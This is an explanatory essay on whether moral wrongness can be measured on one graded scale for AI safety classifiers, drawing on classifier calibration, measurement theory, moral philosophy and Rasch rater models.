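# Whether moral wrongness can be measured on one graded scale for AI safety classifiers

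## What a moral-acceptability score is

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, images or behavior so that a larger system can allow an item, block it or send it to a person for review. News sites run these models on readers' comments, and AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. Other models evaluate acts instead of texts. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi to predict US participants' moral judgments of everyday situations.

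A moral-acceptability score is a number that a person or a model gives to say how acceptable or wrong an act is. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collected such scores by showing people a picture with a written action and asking, "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" People answered from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), and the score was the average of three people's answers. Such a score can lead readers to think of wrongness as something like temperature, a single property that each act has more or less of, with a point on the scale where somebody ought to step in.

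Suppose a reader types "You people are idiots, go back to school" under an article about a school budget, and the site's classifier gives the comment 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The site compares that score with its cut-off, the score at which the system changes its action. With a cut-off of 0.8, the comment appears at once, but with a cut-off of 0.5, it waits for a moderator. The classifier's score alone doesn't determine which happens. *FlexGuard* (2026), a moderation model that scores risk from 0 to 100, comes with suggested cut-offs of 20 for strict use, 40 for moderate use and 60 for loose use, so a text that scores 45 fails under the first two policies and passes under the third. Scores also have milder uses than blocking. For Perspective, a free comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists feedback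 to commenters, help for moderators and filters for readers.

### Four readings of 0.6

Consider three invented items, each of which scores 0.6.

- An advertisement on a marketplace that bans the sale of prescription drugs reads "Mum's leftover codeine, message me." It may be a joke between friends. The model puts the probability that it breaks the rule at 0.6.
- A comment calls a mayor "a clown in a borrowed suit." Ten people rate it. Six call it toxic and four do not, and all ten are sure of their answer.
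- A forum post mocks a classmate's stammer. Ten people rate how serious it is from 0 to 10, and every one of them answers 6.

A site that acts at a score of 0.5 treats the three cases alike, though they have little in common. The advertisement either is an offer or isn't, and checking the seller's account would move the score toward 0 or 1. A similar check wouldn't help with the mayor. Adding a thousand raters would only make the 60 percent a more precise estimate, and the site would still have to decide whose objections count. There is no doubt or disagreement about the stammer, and its score expresses severity, meaning how serious an act or text is.

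A score of 0.6 may also have no stated meaning. Many models end with a step that converts their output to a number between 0 and 1. Squaring every score and the cut-off would turn 0.6 into 0.36 and a cut-off of 0.5 into 0.25, but it wouldn't change any decisions. A classifier can therefore sort items well even if its scores mean nothing beyond their order.

Anyone with labeled data can at least check the probability reading. If 0.6 is a probability, then about 60 of every 100 texts with that score should break the rule. Engineers call this calibration, and models often lack it. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that a guard model can rank unsafe texts well around its threshold and still assign poor probabilities. A guard's design also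 affects its scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons before its verdict. The label-only guard had an average gap of 4.3 percent. The reasoning guard put 99.8 percent of its scores at 0 or 1, so it would hardly ever return 0.6, and its users had almost no range for adjusting a cut-off.

The best-known source of rater shares is Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that ten people, and sometimes more than a hundred, rated each comment, and that the label is the fraction who objected. This fraction doesn't distinguish "toxic" from "very toxic," so six votes out of ten for either one give 0.6. Researchers often then turn the fraction into a yes-or-no classification. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) counts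 a comment as toxic when at least half its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic," and 7.6 percent of the comments meet that threshold.

The share of raters who flag a comment can measure its severity if all raters would rank the comments in the same order and differ only in their rater threshold, which is how serious something must be before a given rater flags it. Worse comments then get more flags. But if four people object to insults and six others object to blasphemy, the share mostly reflects who was on the panel. The label looks the same in both situations, so researchers have to examine the individual votes to tell them apart.

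Vendors publish severity scores. Microsoft's *Harm categories* uses levels from 0 to 7, and *Score definitions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, separates how strongly content matches a category from how sure the model is. Perspective's score is harder to interpret. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, which Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026. They concluded that its score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among raters. Jigsaw normalized the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real comment section.

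Suppose 0.6 were the correct probability that a comment is toxic in the collection where half the comments are toxic. The evidence in the comment would then favor "toxic" by 3 to 2. In a comment section where 8 comments in 100 are toxic, the starting odds are 8 to 92, and the same evidence raises them to 12 to 92. The same comment, with the same score of 0.6, would therefore have about a 12 percent probability of being toxic there.

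People who work with these systems sometimes confuse the readings. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asks whether a sexual-content score of 50 percent means pornography or a short skirt. The question is about severity, but OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Some researchers merge the readings on purpose to compare systems. *Trust The Typical* (2026) converts toxicity scores from one service, severity ratings from 1 to 5 from another model and bare labels from a third into a single "safety score." Such a conversion can preserve the order in which each system ranks content, but a 0.6 from one system still doesn't mean the same thing as a 0.6 from another.

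### Some vocabulary from measurement

Nobody can observe wrongness with an instrument. If it is a quantity at all, it is a latent construct: a property that researchers do not observe directly and infer from several answers or ratings. The standard illustration in Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, is socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. They contrast it with height. Each reading of a person's height is the true height plus an error,

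$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

and if the ruler has no bias, the average of many readings settles on $h$. Averaging many people's ratings of an act works the same way only if there is an $h$ for the ratings to settle on.

Reliability means that a measurement gives repeatable results. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Validity means that a measurement measures what it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, some US health programs chose patients for extra care by using predicted medical costs as a measure of need. Rerunning such a model would have produced the same error. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, partly because their access to care differed, and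 only 18 percent of the patients one such model selected were Black.

Researchers disagree about what validity requires. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict account by the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, on which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this account, nobody can say how well a classifier measures wrongness until someone has shown that wrongness is a single thing to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as always a matter of degree, so a score can be good enough for a purpose even while that question is unresolved.

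An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers mean equal differences in the property, as with degrees Celsius. The distinction matters when ratings are averaged, because averaging assumes equal steps. Park and colleagues averaged their raters' scores, although they had measured agreement between the raters with a statistic that treats the scores as ordinal. Suppose one action receives 2, 2 and 5 and another receives 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. If the step from 4 to 5 is really three times as large as the others, the 5 should count as 7, and the same ratings make the first action more acceptable than the second. If the step is only half as large, they make it less acceptable.

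Finally, a set of answers is unidimensional if one underlying property explains it, apart from noise. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behavior from AI models. They found that a single tendency to refuse could not account for which of the 398 prompts each of 81 AI models passed. The best one-dimensional statistical model scored 0.322 on a measure of prediction error, compared with 0.258 for one with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. Two AI models with the same HarmBench total may therefore fail on quite different kinds of prompts. Stewart and colleagues still grant that a composite score can rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

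### Bad, forbidden, wrong and blameworthy

All this assumes that the raters answered the question they were asked, and that the question was about wrongness. Psychologists have used "moral judgment" for answers about whether an act is bad, forbidden, inappropriate, immoral or blameworthy. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of that literature, sorts these judgments into four classes.

| Class | Typical question | What people judge | Information they use |
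|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How bad is it? | Anything, including accidents | Behavior, outcome |
| Norm judgment | Is it permissible? | An intentional act, usually before it happens | The act |
| Wrongness judgment | Was it morally wrong? | An intentional act that someone has performed | The act, the person's mental states |
| Blame judgment | How much blame does she deserve? | A person, for an intentional act or for an unintended result | Outcome, causation, intention, reasons, whether she could have prevented it |

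The classes seem to differ in whether they come in degrees. In a corpus of a billion words of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times more often in graded phrases ("how bad," "pretty bad") than in all-or-nothing ones. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Blame is also graded, on Malle's account, while people often treat wrongness as a yes-or-no matter. Malle classes "acceptable" as a norm word. So a question like "How morally acceptable is this?" asks people to grade something that English speakers tend not to grade, and although they can answer it, it is less clear what they are grading.

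Some experiments have found differences between the classes. In one by Linke, people judged a theft of $1,000 worth of clothing. How bad they judged it to be depended on whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner, but their judgments of how morally wrong it was stayed constant. In another experiment, 65 percent of one group said it was permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several. If "wrong" meant "not permissible," about 35 percent of a second group should have called the diversion wrong, but 49 percent did.

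Some studies, however, find little difference between kinds of moral judgment. Malle reports two in which ratings of "wrong," "blameworthy" and "forbidden" or "impermissible" hardly differed. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* describes an experiment that tracked people's mouse movements as they answered. Whether they were asked about wrongness or blame had no significant effect on their final answers and only a small effect on the path of the mouse. Malle replies that such studies encourage people to merge the judgments, because they put every question on the same kind of rating scale or put several questions to the same person. That is plausible, but the raters of a safety dataset also rate many items on one scale, so they may merge the judgments too.

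People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In a study that used a scale from "permissible" to "forbidden," a quarter of the events were bad accidents. It is unclear what forbidding an accident would mean, and Malle suspects that many participants answered a question about blame instead.

A safety score based on harm does not necessarily measure wrongness, because harm can be accidental or justified. In Malle's example, a father hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Content can also score high when nobody has done wrong. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide shows a frame from a war film with a violence score of 0.86, although filming a battle scene wrongs nobody. A score based on policy violation reflects a norm judgment under a company's rules, which may forbid harmless things and usually allow a politely worded lie that ruins a colleague.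 Blame extends beyond wrongness to some unintended harm, such as that caused by a careless driver, and it lessens when the person had a good excuse. Questions about harm, policy violation, blame and wrongness will probably get much the same answer in plain cases of deliberate cruelty, but the answers differ for accidents, justified harm, fiction and bad rules, which are common in moderation queues.

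### Two questions

There are therefore two questions. The first is whether wrongness is a single graded property that very different acts, such as a theft, a slur and a broken promise, all have to some degree. The second is whether using a single cut-off requires such a property.

The answers may be independent of each other. An examiner in a driving test adds up faults in steering, use of mirrors and response to signs, and fails anyone above a fixed total. The pass mark may serve road safety well enough even though the faults don't measure a single ability. And even a perfect scale of wrongness would not determine where a news site should put its cut-off, because that also depends on how bad it is to silence a harmless comment and how bad it is to publish a vicious one. A site that says "We hold comments above 0.6 for review" is only describing its procedure. If it says "Everything above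 0.6 is worse than everything below it", it is making a claim about the comments themselves, which requires at least a common order among them.

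## Whether wrongness comes in degrees, and in degrees of one thing

A theft and a slur can be ranked by wrongness only if some wrong acts are more wrong than others, and some philosophers have denied that. Hurka (2019) recounts in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* that certain Stoics thought all moral mistakes are equal, because anyone who makes one, large or small, fails to act correctly. A present-day philosopher could instead argue that "wrong" means "not permitted", and that because an act is either permitted or not, it can't be more or less wrong.

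Peterson's *Ethics in the Gray Area* calls a weaker position the binary theory. On this theory, every act that has a moral status is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Murder can still be worse than speeding, even if both are entirely wrong. The usual form of utilitarianism is binary: an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative, and wrong otherwise. So someone who could easily have saved ten people acts wrongly whether they save nine or none. A utilitarian needs some notion besides "wrong" to tell these two failures apart.

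### More seriously wrong

Hurka concedes that "wrong" has no degrees but defines a related property that does, being *seriously* wrong. He compares this to height. Tallness comes in degrees, but being over six feet tall doesn't, since a person either is or isn't. Yet someone of six feet ten is well over six feet, and someone of six feet one is only just over. In the same way, the features that make acts wrong can be stronger or weaker, and wrong acts can differ in how seriously wrong they are. Murder is more serious than stealing a car, which is more serious than breaking a promise to have lunch. More serious wrongs call for more guilt and, other things being equal, more blame and punishment. These responses are only a rough guide to seriousness, because a sadistic motive also adds to blame and duress reduces it.

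It is harder to say what seriousness consists of. Hurka starts from W. D. Ross's theory, on which people have several duties of different strengths, such as duties to keep promises, to help others and not to kill. When duties conflict, people have to weigh their strengths against each other. If a wrong act fulfills no duty, its seriousness is the strength of the duty it violates. But many wrong acts also fulfill a duty, and then there are at least two ways to measure their seriousness. On the absolute-strength view, it is still the strength of the violated duty, while on the gap view, one subtracts the strength of the duty the act fulfilled.

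The absolute-strength view and the gap view can rank the same two acts in opposite orders. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfills one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfills one of strength 1. The first act is more serious on the absolute-strength view, which compares the violated duties (10 against 6), but less serious on the gap view, which compares the differences in strength between the violated and fulfilled duties (4 against 5).

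For failures to do good, the gap view seems clearly better. A person who ought to save ten people from drowning, but saves only six to catch the start of a TV show, has done less wrong than someone who saves nobody. The absolute-strength view treats the two alike. It is less clear which view is better for deontological duties, such as the duty not to kill, which are not duties to promote the good. A doctor who kills one person and uses the organs to save five has fulfilled a weighty duty to save lives, but Hurka doubts that this makes the killing much less serious. It must make some difference, though, since killing one to save nineteen seems less serious than killing one to save two.

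Hurka therefore suggests combining the absolute-strength and gap views for deontological wrongs. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permitted only if it saves at least twenty lives. On the absolute-strength view, killing one person to save five is then as serious as failing to save twenty. On the gap view, it is as serious as failing to save fifteen. Weighting the two views equally gives 17.5. Killing one to save nineteen likewise comes to 10.5, although saving one more life would have made it permissible. Failing to save one person whom one ought to have saved comes to 1. So the seriousness of a killing jumps as soon as the killing becomes wrong, while the seriousness of failing to help rises from zero in even steps.

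The weights are as open to dispute as the views. If absolute strength has weight $w$ and the gap has weight $1-w$, the two acts in the earlier example score $4+6w$ and $5+w$. The first is more serious if $w$ is above one fifth and less serious if it is below. So two people could agree on the strength of every duty and still rank these acts differently. Hurka admits to having no decisive argument against someone who applies the gap view to everything.

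Some moral theories don't allow for degrees of wrongness. Under Kant's test, an act is wrong if a situation in which everyone acted on the same principle would contradict itself, and a situation either contradicts itself or doesn't. On a straightforward reading, this makes a lying promise to have lunch as wrong as murder. Hurka considers that implication a strong objection to the theory, and most people probably would too.

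### Wrongness as a quantity

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, can account for degrees more easily, because consequences can be a little better or a lot better. Norcross (2006) argues in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* that they should give up the line between right and wrong. Suppose people of a certain income ought to give 10 percent of it to charity. Smith is wavering between 9 and 10 percent, and Jones between 11 and 12. If persuading either of them to give the higher amount would raise another $5,000, a utilitarian has no reason to spend more time on Smith than on Jones, although only Smith would do wrong by giving the lower amount. Norcross holds that the moral facts about a set of options are which are better than which, and by how much, and that there is no further fact that one of them is right. A society might still be happier if it drew a line and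 punished people who crossed it, but the line would be a convention.

Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, keeps the words "right" and "wrong" but treats them as matters of degree. In the main example, Betsy breaks a promise to see a documentary with a friend and stays home to play video games. This is wrong, but burgling his house, or going to the film and blowing up the theater, would have been worse. The moral distance between keeping the promise and breaking it is much smaller than the distance between breaking it and mass murder. The threshold for "wrong" depends on context, as the threshold for "tall" does. A seven-story building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. Similarly, giving away 40 percent of one's income looks right compared with what most people give, but it can seem to fall short when the only alternative under discussion is 50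 percent.

Rob Lawlor objects that degrees of goodness don't guarantee degrees of rightness. Distances in a long-jump competition vary continuously, but a larger margin of victory doesn't make someone more of a winner. Sinhababu accepts this but argues that yes-or-no properties can't easily produce degrees, even though a cut-off easily turns a continuous property into a yes-or-no one. Stealing a child's most beloved stuffed animal is worse than stealing one the child hardly cares about, though both are equally thefts. If being a theft were all that made them wrong, nothing would explain why one is worse.

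This is a good argument that something behind wrongness comes in degrees, but a weaker one for a single scale. The two thefts differ in only one respect, and Betsy's options are so far apart that almost any theory would rank them the same way.

Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, gives an explicit formula. How wrong an act is depends on how much better the alternatives were and on how easily the person could have brought themselves to choose them. Easiness runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (no difficulty). With two options, the wrongness of the worse one is the value lost multiplied by the easiness of the better one. If the better act is worth 100 and the worse one 10, the wrongness is 90 × 0.1 = 9 when the better act was very hard, and 90 × 0.9 = 81 when it was easy. For any number of options, the formula is

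$$W(x)=\int_{V(x)}^{V_{\max}}\max\{E(y): V(y)\ge z\}\,dz,$$

where $V$ is the value of an act's consequences, $V_{\max}$ is the value of the best option and $E$ is easiness. For each level of value $z$ that the act fell short of, one takes the easiness of the easiest act that would have reached it, and adds these up. Suppose someone does an act worth 0 when the only alternative was worth 1,000 and had an easiness of 0.5. The wrongness is 500. If there was also an option worth 500 with an easiness of 0.99, the wrongness rises to 0.99 × 500 + 0.5 × 500 = 745, because the person also passed up an easy improvement.

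The wrongness of an act depends on what else the person could have done, even if we drop the easiness term on the grounds that difficulty affects only blame and not how wrong the act is. A description of the act alone often doesn't reveal those alternatives. The formula yields a single number only because $V$ already puts pain, humiliation and lost money on a common scale, so it can't show that such a scale exists.

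### Partly right and partly wrong

Degrees of seriousness are different from what Peterson calls the gradualist hypothesis, which is that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. A person who accepts the binary theory can agree that murder is worse than speeding, but not that an act can lie between right and wrong. Peterson borrows the example of a noisy party from Tom Dougherty. At 8 p.m. the noise is clearly not wrong, at 3 a.m. it clearly is, and at midnight it is hard to say. Dougherty treats this as vagueness. A gradualist doesn't have to, since there could be a category between right and wrong with sharp boundaries.

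The two kinds of degree can vary independently. Pushing into a line for no reason is entirely wrong but not very serious. A doctor who has promised the last dose of a drug to one dying patient, and gives it to another with a better chance of recovery, may have done something partly right and partly wrong, with a life at stake. A scale from "unacceptable" to "acceptable," like the five-point scale Park and colleagues used, leaves raters to decide which kind of degree they are reporting, so a 3 could mean either a minor wrong or an act that is partly right and partly wrong.

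Multidimensional consequentialism holds that acts can be partly wrong because several things matter morally. If total well-being and equality both matter, and no option is best in both respects, then every option is right to some degree and wrong to some degree. On this theory, rightness and wrongness come in degrees only where there are several moral dimensions, and an act that is wrong on any dimension can't be entirely right.

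Both claims are open to objection. If producing 99 units of good when 100 were available is closer to being right than producing none, one dimension is enough for degrees. And breaking a lunch date to pull a child out of a pond seems entirely right, even though it breaks a promise. If these objections succeed, we can't infer from people's willingness to grade acts how many dimensions they are using. Researchers have to test that separately, with statistics. Peterson also warns against inferring that wrongness comes in degrees from the fact that value does. *The Magic Flute* is good for its music and somewhat bad for its libretto, but a moral theory can take account of such mixtures of good and bad and still count each act as simply right or wrong.

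### What a single number requires

Suppose, then, that wrong acts do differ in seriousness. To represent this with numbers, one needs to give each act $x$ a score $W(x)$ such that

$$W(x)\ge W(y)\quad\text{exactly when } x \text{ is at least as wrong as } y.$$

To score acts by wrongness on one scale, we must be able to compare any two acts, as we can any two numbers, so that either one is worse or they are equally wrong. The order must also be transitive, meaning that if $x$ is at least as wrong as $y$, and $y$ is at least as wrong as $z$, then $x$ is at least as wrong as $z$. For a finite collection of acts, these two conditions are enough. We can set each act's score to the number of acts in the collection that it is at least as wrong as, counting itself, and the scores will reproduce the order.

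Majority judgments can be intransitive even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank a theft, a slur and a lie from worst to least bad. The first ranks them theft, slur, lie; the second slur, lie, theft; and the third lie, theft, slur. By two votes to one, the theft is worse than the slur, the slur is worse than the lie, and the lie is worse than the theft, so no set of three scores can match all three majority judgments.

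Scores of this kind are only ordinal. Sinhababu's claim that one of Betsy's options is much further from a second than the second is from a third compares differences, which requires an interval scale. Hurka's claim that the duty not to murder is more than ten times stronger than the duty to keep a promise requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Hurka thinks intuition supplies rough measures of this sort. It may do so for murder and a broken lunch date, but this is much less obvious for a slur and a theft.

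Gustafsson uses a case from Donald Regan to show why it matters how much worse one wrong is than another. A person has three options. One is certain to be a minor wrong, and each of the other two is equally likely to be right or a major wrong. If a right act scores 0, a minor wrong 1 and a major wrong 100, the safe option has an expected wrongness of 1 and each gamble has 50, so a conscientious person would choose the safe option. If the minor wrong scores 90 instead, the gambles are better. The order of the outcomes is the same in both situations, so an ordinal scale can't distinguish them.

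### Two unlike wrongs

Requiring every pair of wrongs to be comparable may already be too strong. If a hospital clerk reads a neighbor's medical file out of curiosity, and a builder adds $300 of imaginary work to a customer's bill, many people would say that neither act is worse. If the two acts were equally wrong, raising the false charge to $310 would make the builder's act worse than the clerk's. Many people would probably still say that neither is worse, which suggests that the two acts may not be comparable.

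1. Neither the snooping nor the $300 fraud is worse than the other.
2. The $310 fraud is worse than the $300 fraud.
3. The $310 fraud is not worse than the snooping.

If the snooping and the $300 fraud were equally wrong, anything worse than the fraud would also be worse than the snooping. The $310 fraud would then be worse than the snooping, by step 2, which contradicts step 3. So the two original acts are not equally wrong, and neither is worse. No pair of scores can represent this, because one of two different numbers is always higher.

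Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument because the usual version makes one of two good things slightly better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a version about preferences goes back to the 1950s. Joseph Raz applied it to values in 1986, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinetist, and Ruth Chang later named it. Andersson and Herlitz conclude in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that real numbers can't accurately represent values if such cases are possible. The original examples concern what is better, but the argument extends naturally to what is wrong. Scalar consequentialists derive wrongness from the value of outcomes, Hurka derives its seriousness from the strength of duties, and either the values or the strengths may be impossible to compare.

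Some philosophers reject the argument, replying that one of the two acts may be worse even though nobody can tell which, or that the extra $10 may really settle which is worse. A complete ranking would then exist, and a single scale could be correct even though nobody knew how to place acts on it. This can't be ruled out, but it gives little help to someone who has to assign the scores.

John Broome replies, in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, that the comparison is vague. In a series of colors running from pure red to bluish purple, some are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, some are definitely not, and those in between are borderline cases. Broome thinks "better than" works the same way. In a borderline case, each way of making the phrase precise ranks the two things, but different ways rank them differently, so neither is *definitely* better. *The small improvement argument*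 (2008) makes the related criticism that the argument in its title fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

Suppose the snooping scores $10w$ and the $300 fraud scores $10(1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight of privacy against property, and "worse" is vague enough to allow any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6. If the fraud's score grows in proportion to the money, the $310 fraud scores higher than the snooping when $w$ is 0.4 (about 6.2 to 4) and lower when $w$ is 0.6 (about 4.1 to 6). A $600 fraud scores higher throughout the range, by 12 to 4 at one end and 8 to 6 at the other. On this account there are many acceptable scales of wrongness, and a designer who publishes one number has picked one of them. The scales rank acts that are far apart the same way and differ on close calls between unlike acts, which affects a cut-off only when the acts lie near it.

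Broome once argued, more ambitiously, that vagueness leaves no room for true incomparability. His argument relied on a "collapsing principle", which says that if it is definitely false that Y is better than X, but not definitely false that X is better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays and otherwise doesn't care about size. France is a borderline case of a large country, and Ireland is definitely not large. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

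Broome's remaining case rests partly on a puzzle about Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for France. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain in order to stay, and the next day accepts a more dangerous one. If staying is truly incomparable with both journeys, neither choice was wrong, yet he has ended up with a worse outcome than he could have had. If the comparison is only vague, then on every way of making "better" precise, one of his two choices was a mistake. That seems the more sensible verdict. But the puzzle doesn't show that all hard comparisons are vague, and *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) offers a formal model that allows vagueness and incommensurability together.

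Chang has a different objection to Broome. People can settle a vague question by deciding on an answer. If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald, they can agree to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But if they agree to call the fraud worse than the snooping, the question of which is worse seems as open as before. Chang concludes that some pairs are "on a par," a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

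Chang argues in small steps that such pairs are comparable. A fraud of five cents is clearly less wrong than the snooping, so those two are comparable. If the amount rises a little at a time, no small increase seems to make them incomparable, so the snooping and the $300 fraud must be comparable too. Critics contest this reasoning, which resembles the old argument that removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else. But even if Chang is right, a single score still can't represent the pair. Equal scores for the snooping and the $300 fraud would make the $310 fraud worse than the snooping, and unequal scores would make one of the original acts worse than the other. Only a partial order would remain, with murder above both acts and no fixed order between them.

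## What item response theory requires of a single scale

If many people answer questions about many acts, their answers should show different statistical patterns if they reflect a single property than if they reflect several unrelated ones. Item response theory is a family of models that infer a latent property from the probabilities of answers to several questions. Psychologists developed these models for tests, where the latent property is usually a person's ability.

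Researchers use moral ratings to try to measure how severe an act or a text is. Raters answer questions about it, such as "Is this insulting?" or "Does it call for violence?" The closest parallel is an essay exam in which several examiners mark each essay for grammar, structure and argument, and some examiners are stricter than others.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Georg Rasch published the simplest model of this kind in 1960, and John Linacre extended it to raters in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply Linacre's version to language models that rate hate speech:

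$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a rater gives a text response $k$ to a question, and $p_{k-1}$ is the probability of the next response down. The left side is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks the higher of two neighboring responses. It depends on four terms:

- $\theta$ is the text's position on the latent scale. On a scale of wrongness, it would be the severity of the act.
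- $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question. "Does it call for killing people?" takes a more serious text to get a yes than "Is it disrespectful?" does.
- $\alpha$ is the rater threshold. Rasch papers call it the rater's "severity", and a rater with a high value flags less.
- $\tau_k$ is the response threshold, or how much more it takes to move from response $k-1$ to response $k$, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree."

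A yes-or-no question has only one response threshold, which we can set to 0. Suppose a comment has $\theta = 1.5$ and the question has $\delta = 0.5$. For a rater with $\alpha = 0$, the log-odds of a yes are $1.5 - 0.5 - 0 = 1$. That makes the odds about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73. For a rater with $\alpha = 1.5$, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. The table also includes a milder comment and a worse one.

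| Probability of a yes | Comment A ($\theta=0.5$) | Comment B ($\theta=1.5$) | Comment C ($\theta=2.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater with $\alpha=0$ | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Rater with $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Both raters are most likely to flag C and least likely to flag A, so they rank the comments in the same order even though they will often disagree about a particular one. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues point out in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* that raters with very different thresholds *should* give different answers, and that what matters is whether each rater is consistent. The share of raters who flag a comment depends on the panel, but $\theta$ doesn't. On a panel of raters like the first, 73 percent would flag comment B, compared with 38 percent on a panel like the second.

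This works because the terms only add and subtract. When the same rater answers the same question about two texts, the other terms cancel and the log-odds differ by $\theta_1-\theta_2$. If a rater flags only one of B and C, it will be C 73 percent of the time, whether $\alpha$ is 0 or 1.5. Rasch researchers call the general requirement invariance, meaning that the scale has to work the same way for all raters, texts and questions.

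The method needs raters to overlap in the comments they rate. If one person rates only comments about football and another only comments about war, a difference between their ratings could reflect how strict the raters are or how nasty the comments are, and nobody can tell which. The thresholds also have to stay fixed, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that they can drift over time. *VetScore* (2026) uses a more flexible version of the method, with separate response thresholds for each rater, to estimate how harmful claims about animal health could be.

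### Assumptions and checks

The model assumes that there is only one dimension, and that a rater's answers are independent once we know $\theta$ and the other terms. If we know how serious a comment is, learning that someone called it threatening shouldn't help us predict whether they also called it frightening. Researchers check this by subtracting the predicted answers from the actual ones and looking for patterns in the differences, called residuals. If the residuals for "threatening" and "frightening" rise and fall together, the two questions may be near duplicates, or fear may be a second dimension.

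A single dimension also restricts the correlations between questions. Suppose four questions correlate with the latent property at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. In a model with one factor (a statistical dimension that the questions share), the correlation between any two questions is the product of their correlations with that property. The first two questions then correlate at 0.56 and the last two at 0.30, and the product of these correlations is 0.168. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives 0.48 × 0.35, which is also 0.168. If the first two questions correlated at 0.70 instead, the products would be 0.21 and 0.168, and one factor couldn't account for both. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (van Bork, 2016) shows that holding the other questions constant in a one-factor model should always bring the correlation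 between two questions closer to zero. For the first two questions in the original example, it falls from 0.56 to 0.40.

Another assumption is monotonicity, which means that a more serious text never has a lower chance of a yes. "Is it rude?" might fail here, because a politely worded call for a massacre is much worse than an insult but less rude. Item-fit statistics can reveal such problems. *DRIVE-T* (2025), a method for choosing test questions about charts, uses the two standard ones, infit and outfit. Outfit divides each squared residual by the variance the model predicts and averages the results, so it should be close to 1. If 20 answers each have a 95 percent chance of being yes and one is no, outfit is 1. If three are no, it is about 2.9, which suggests that something besides severity affects the answers. Infit gives less weight to such unlikely answers and more to those whose chance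 of being yes is near 50 percent.

For questions with several responses, researchers also check that the response thresholds are in order. For example, suppose a question has the responses "disagree," "neutral" and "agree," and a text has $\theta-\delta-\alpha=0$. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, "neutral" has a probability of 0.58. If they are 1 and −1, its probability is 0.16, and it isn't the most likely response for any text, so the three responses don't mark three successive levels. Raters can agree closely even when the thresholds are out of order, as Sachdeva and Boudol found when language models rated calls for violence.

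### Differential functioning

Differential functioning is a failure of invariance in which a question or a rater works differently for different groups or topics. For example, a judge might mark one school's pupils more harshly than equally good pupils elsewhere. To test for it, Sachdeva and Boudol add a term to the equation for each combination of rater and topic. If the term is clearly different from zero, the rater's threshold changes with the topic, and a single $\alpha$ doesn't describe that rater.

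Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, studies whether a common survey measure of authoritarianism works the same way for Black and white Americans. The measure has four questions about which qualities people value in children. Black Americans score higher on it than white Americans but support more egalitarian policies. One possible reason is that valuing respect for elders reflects family norms in one group and a liking for hierarchy in the other. After Zheng allowed for such differences, the gap in scores shrank but didn't disappear.

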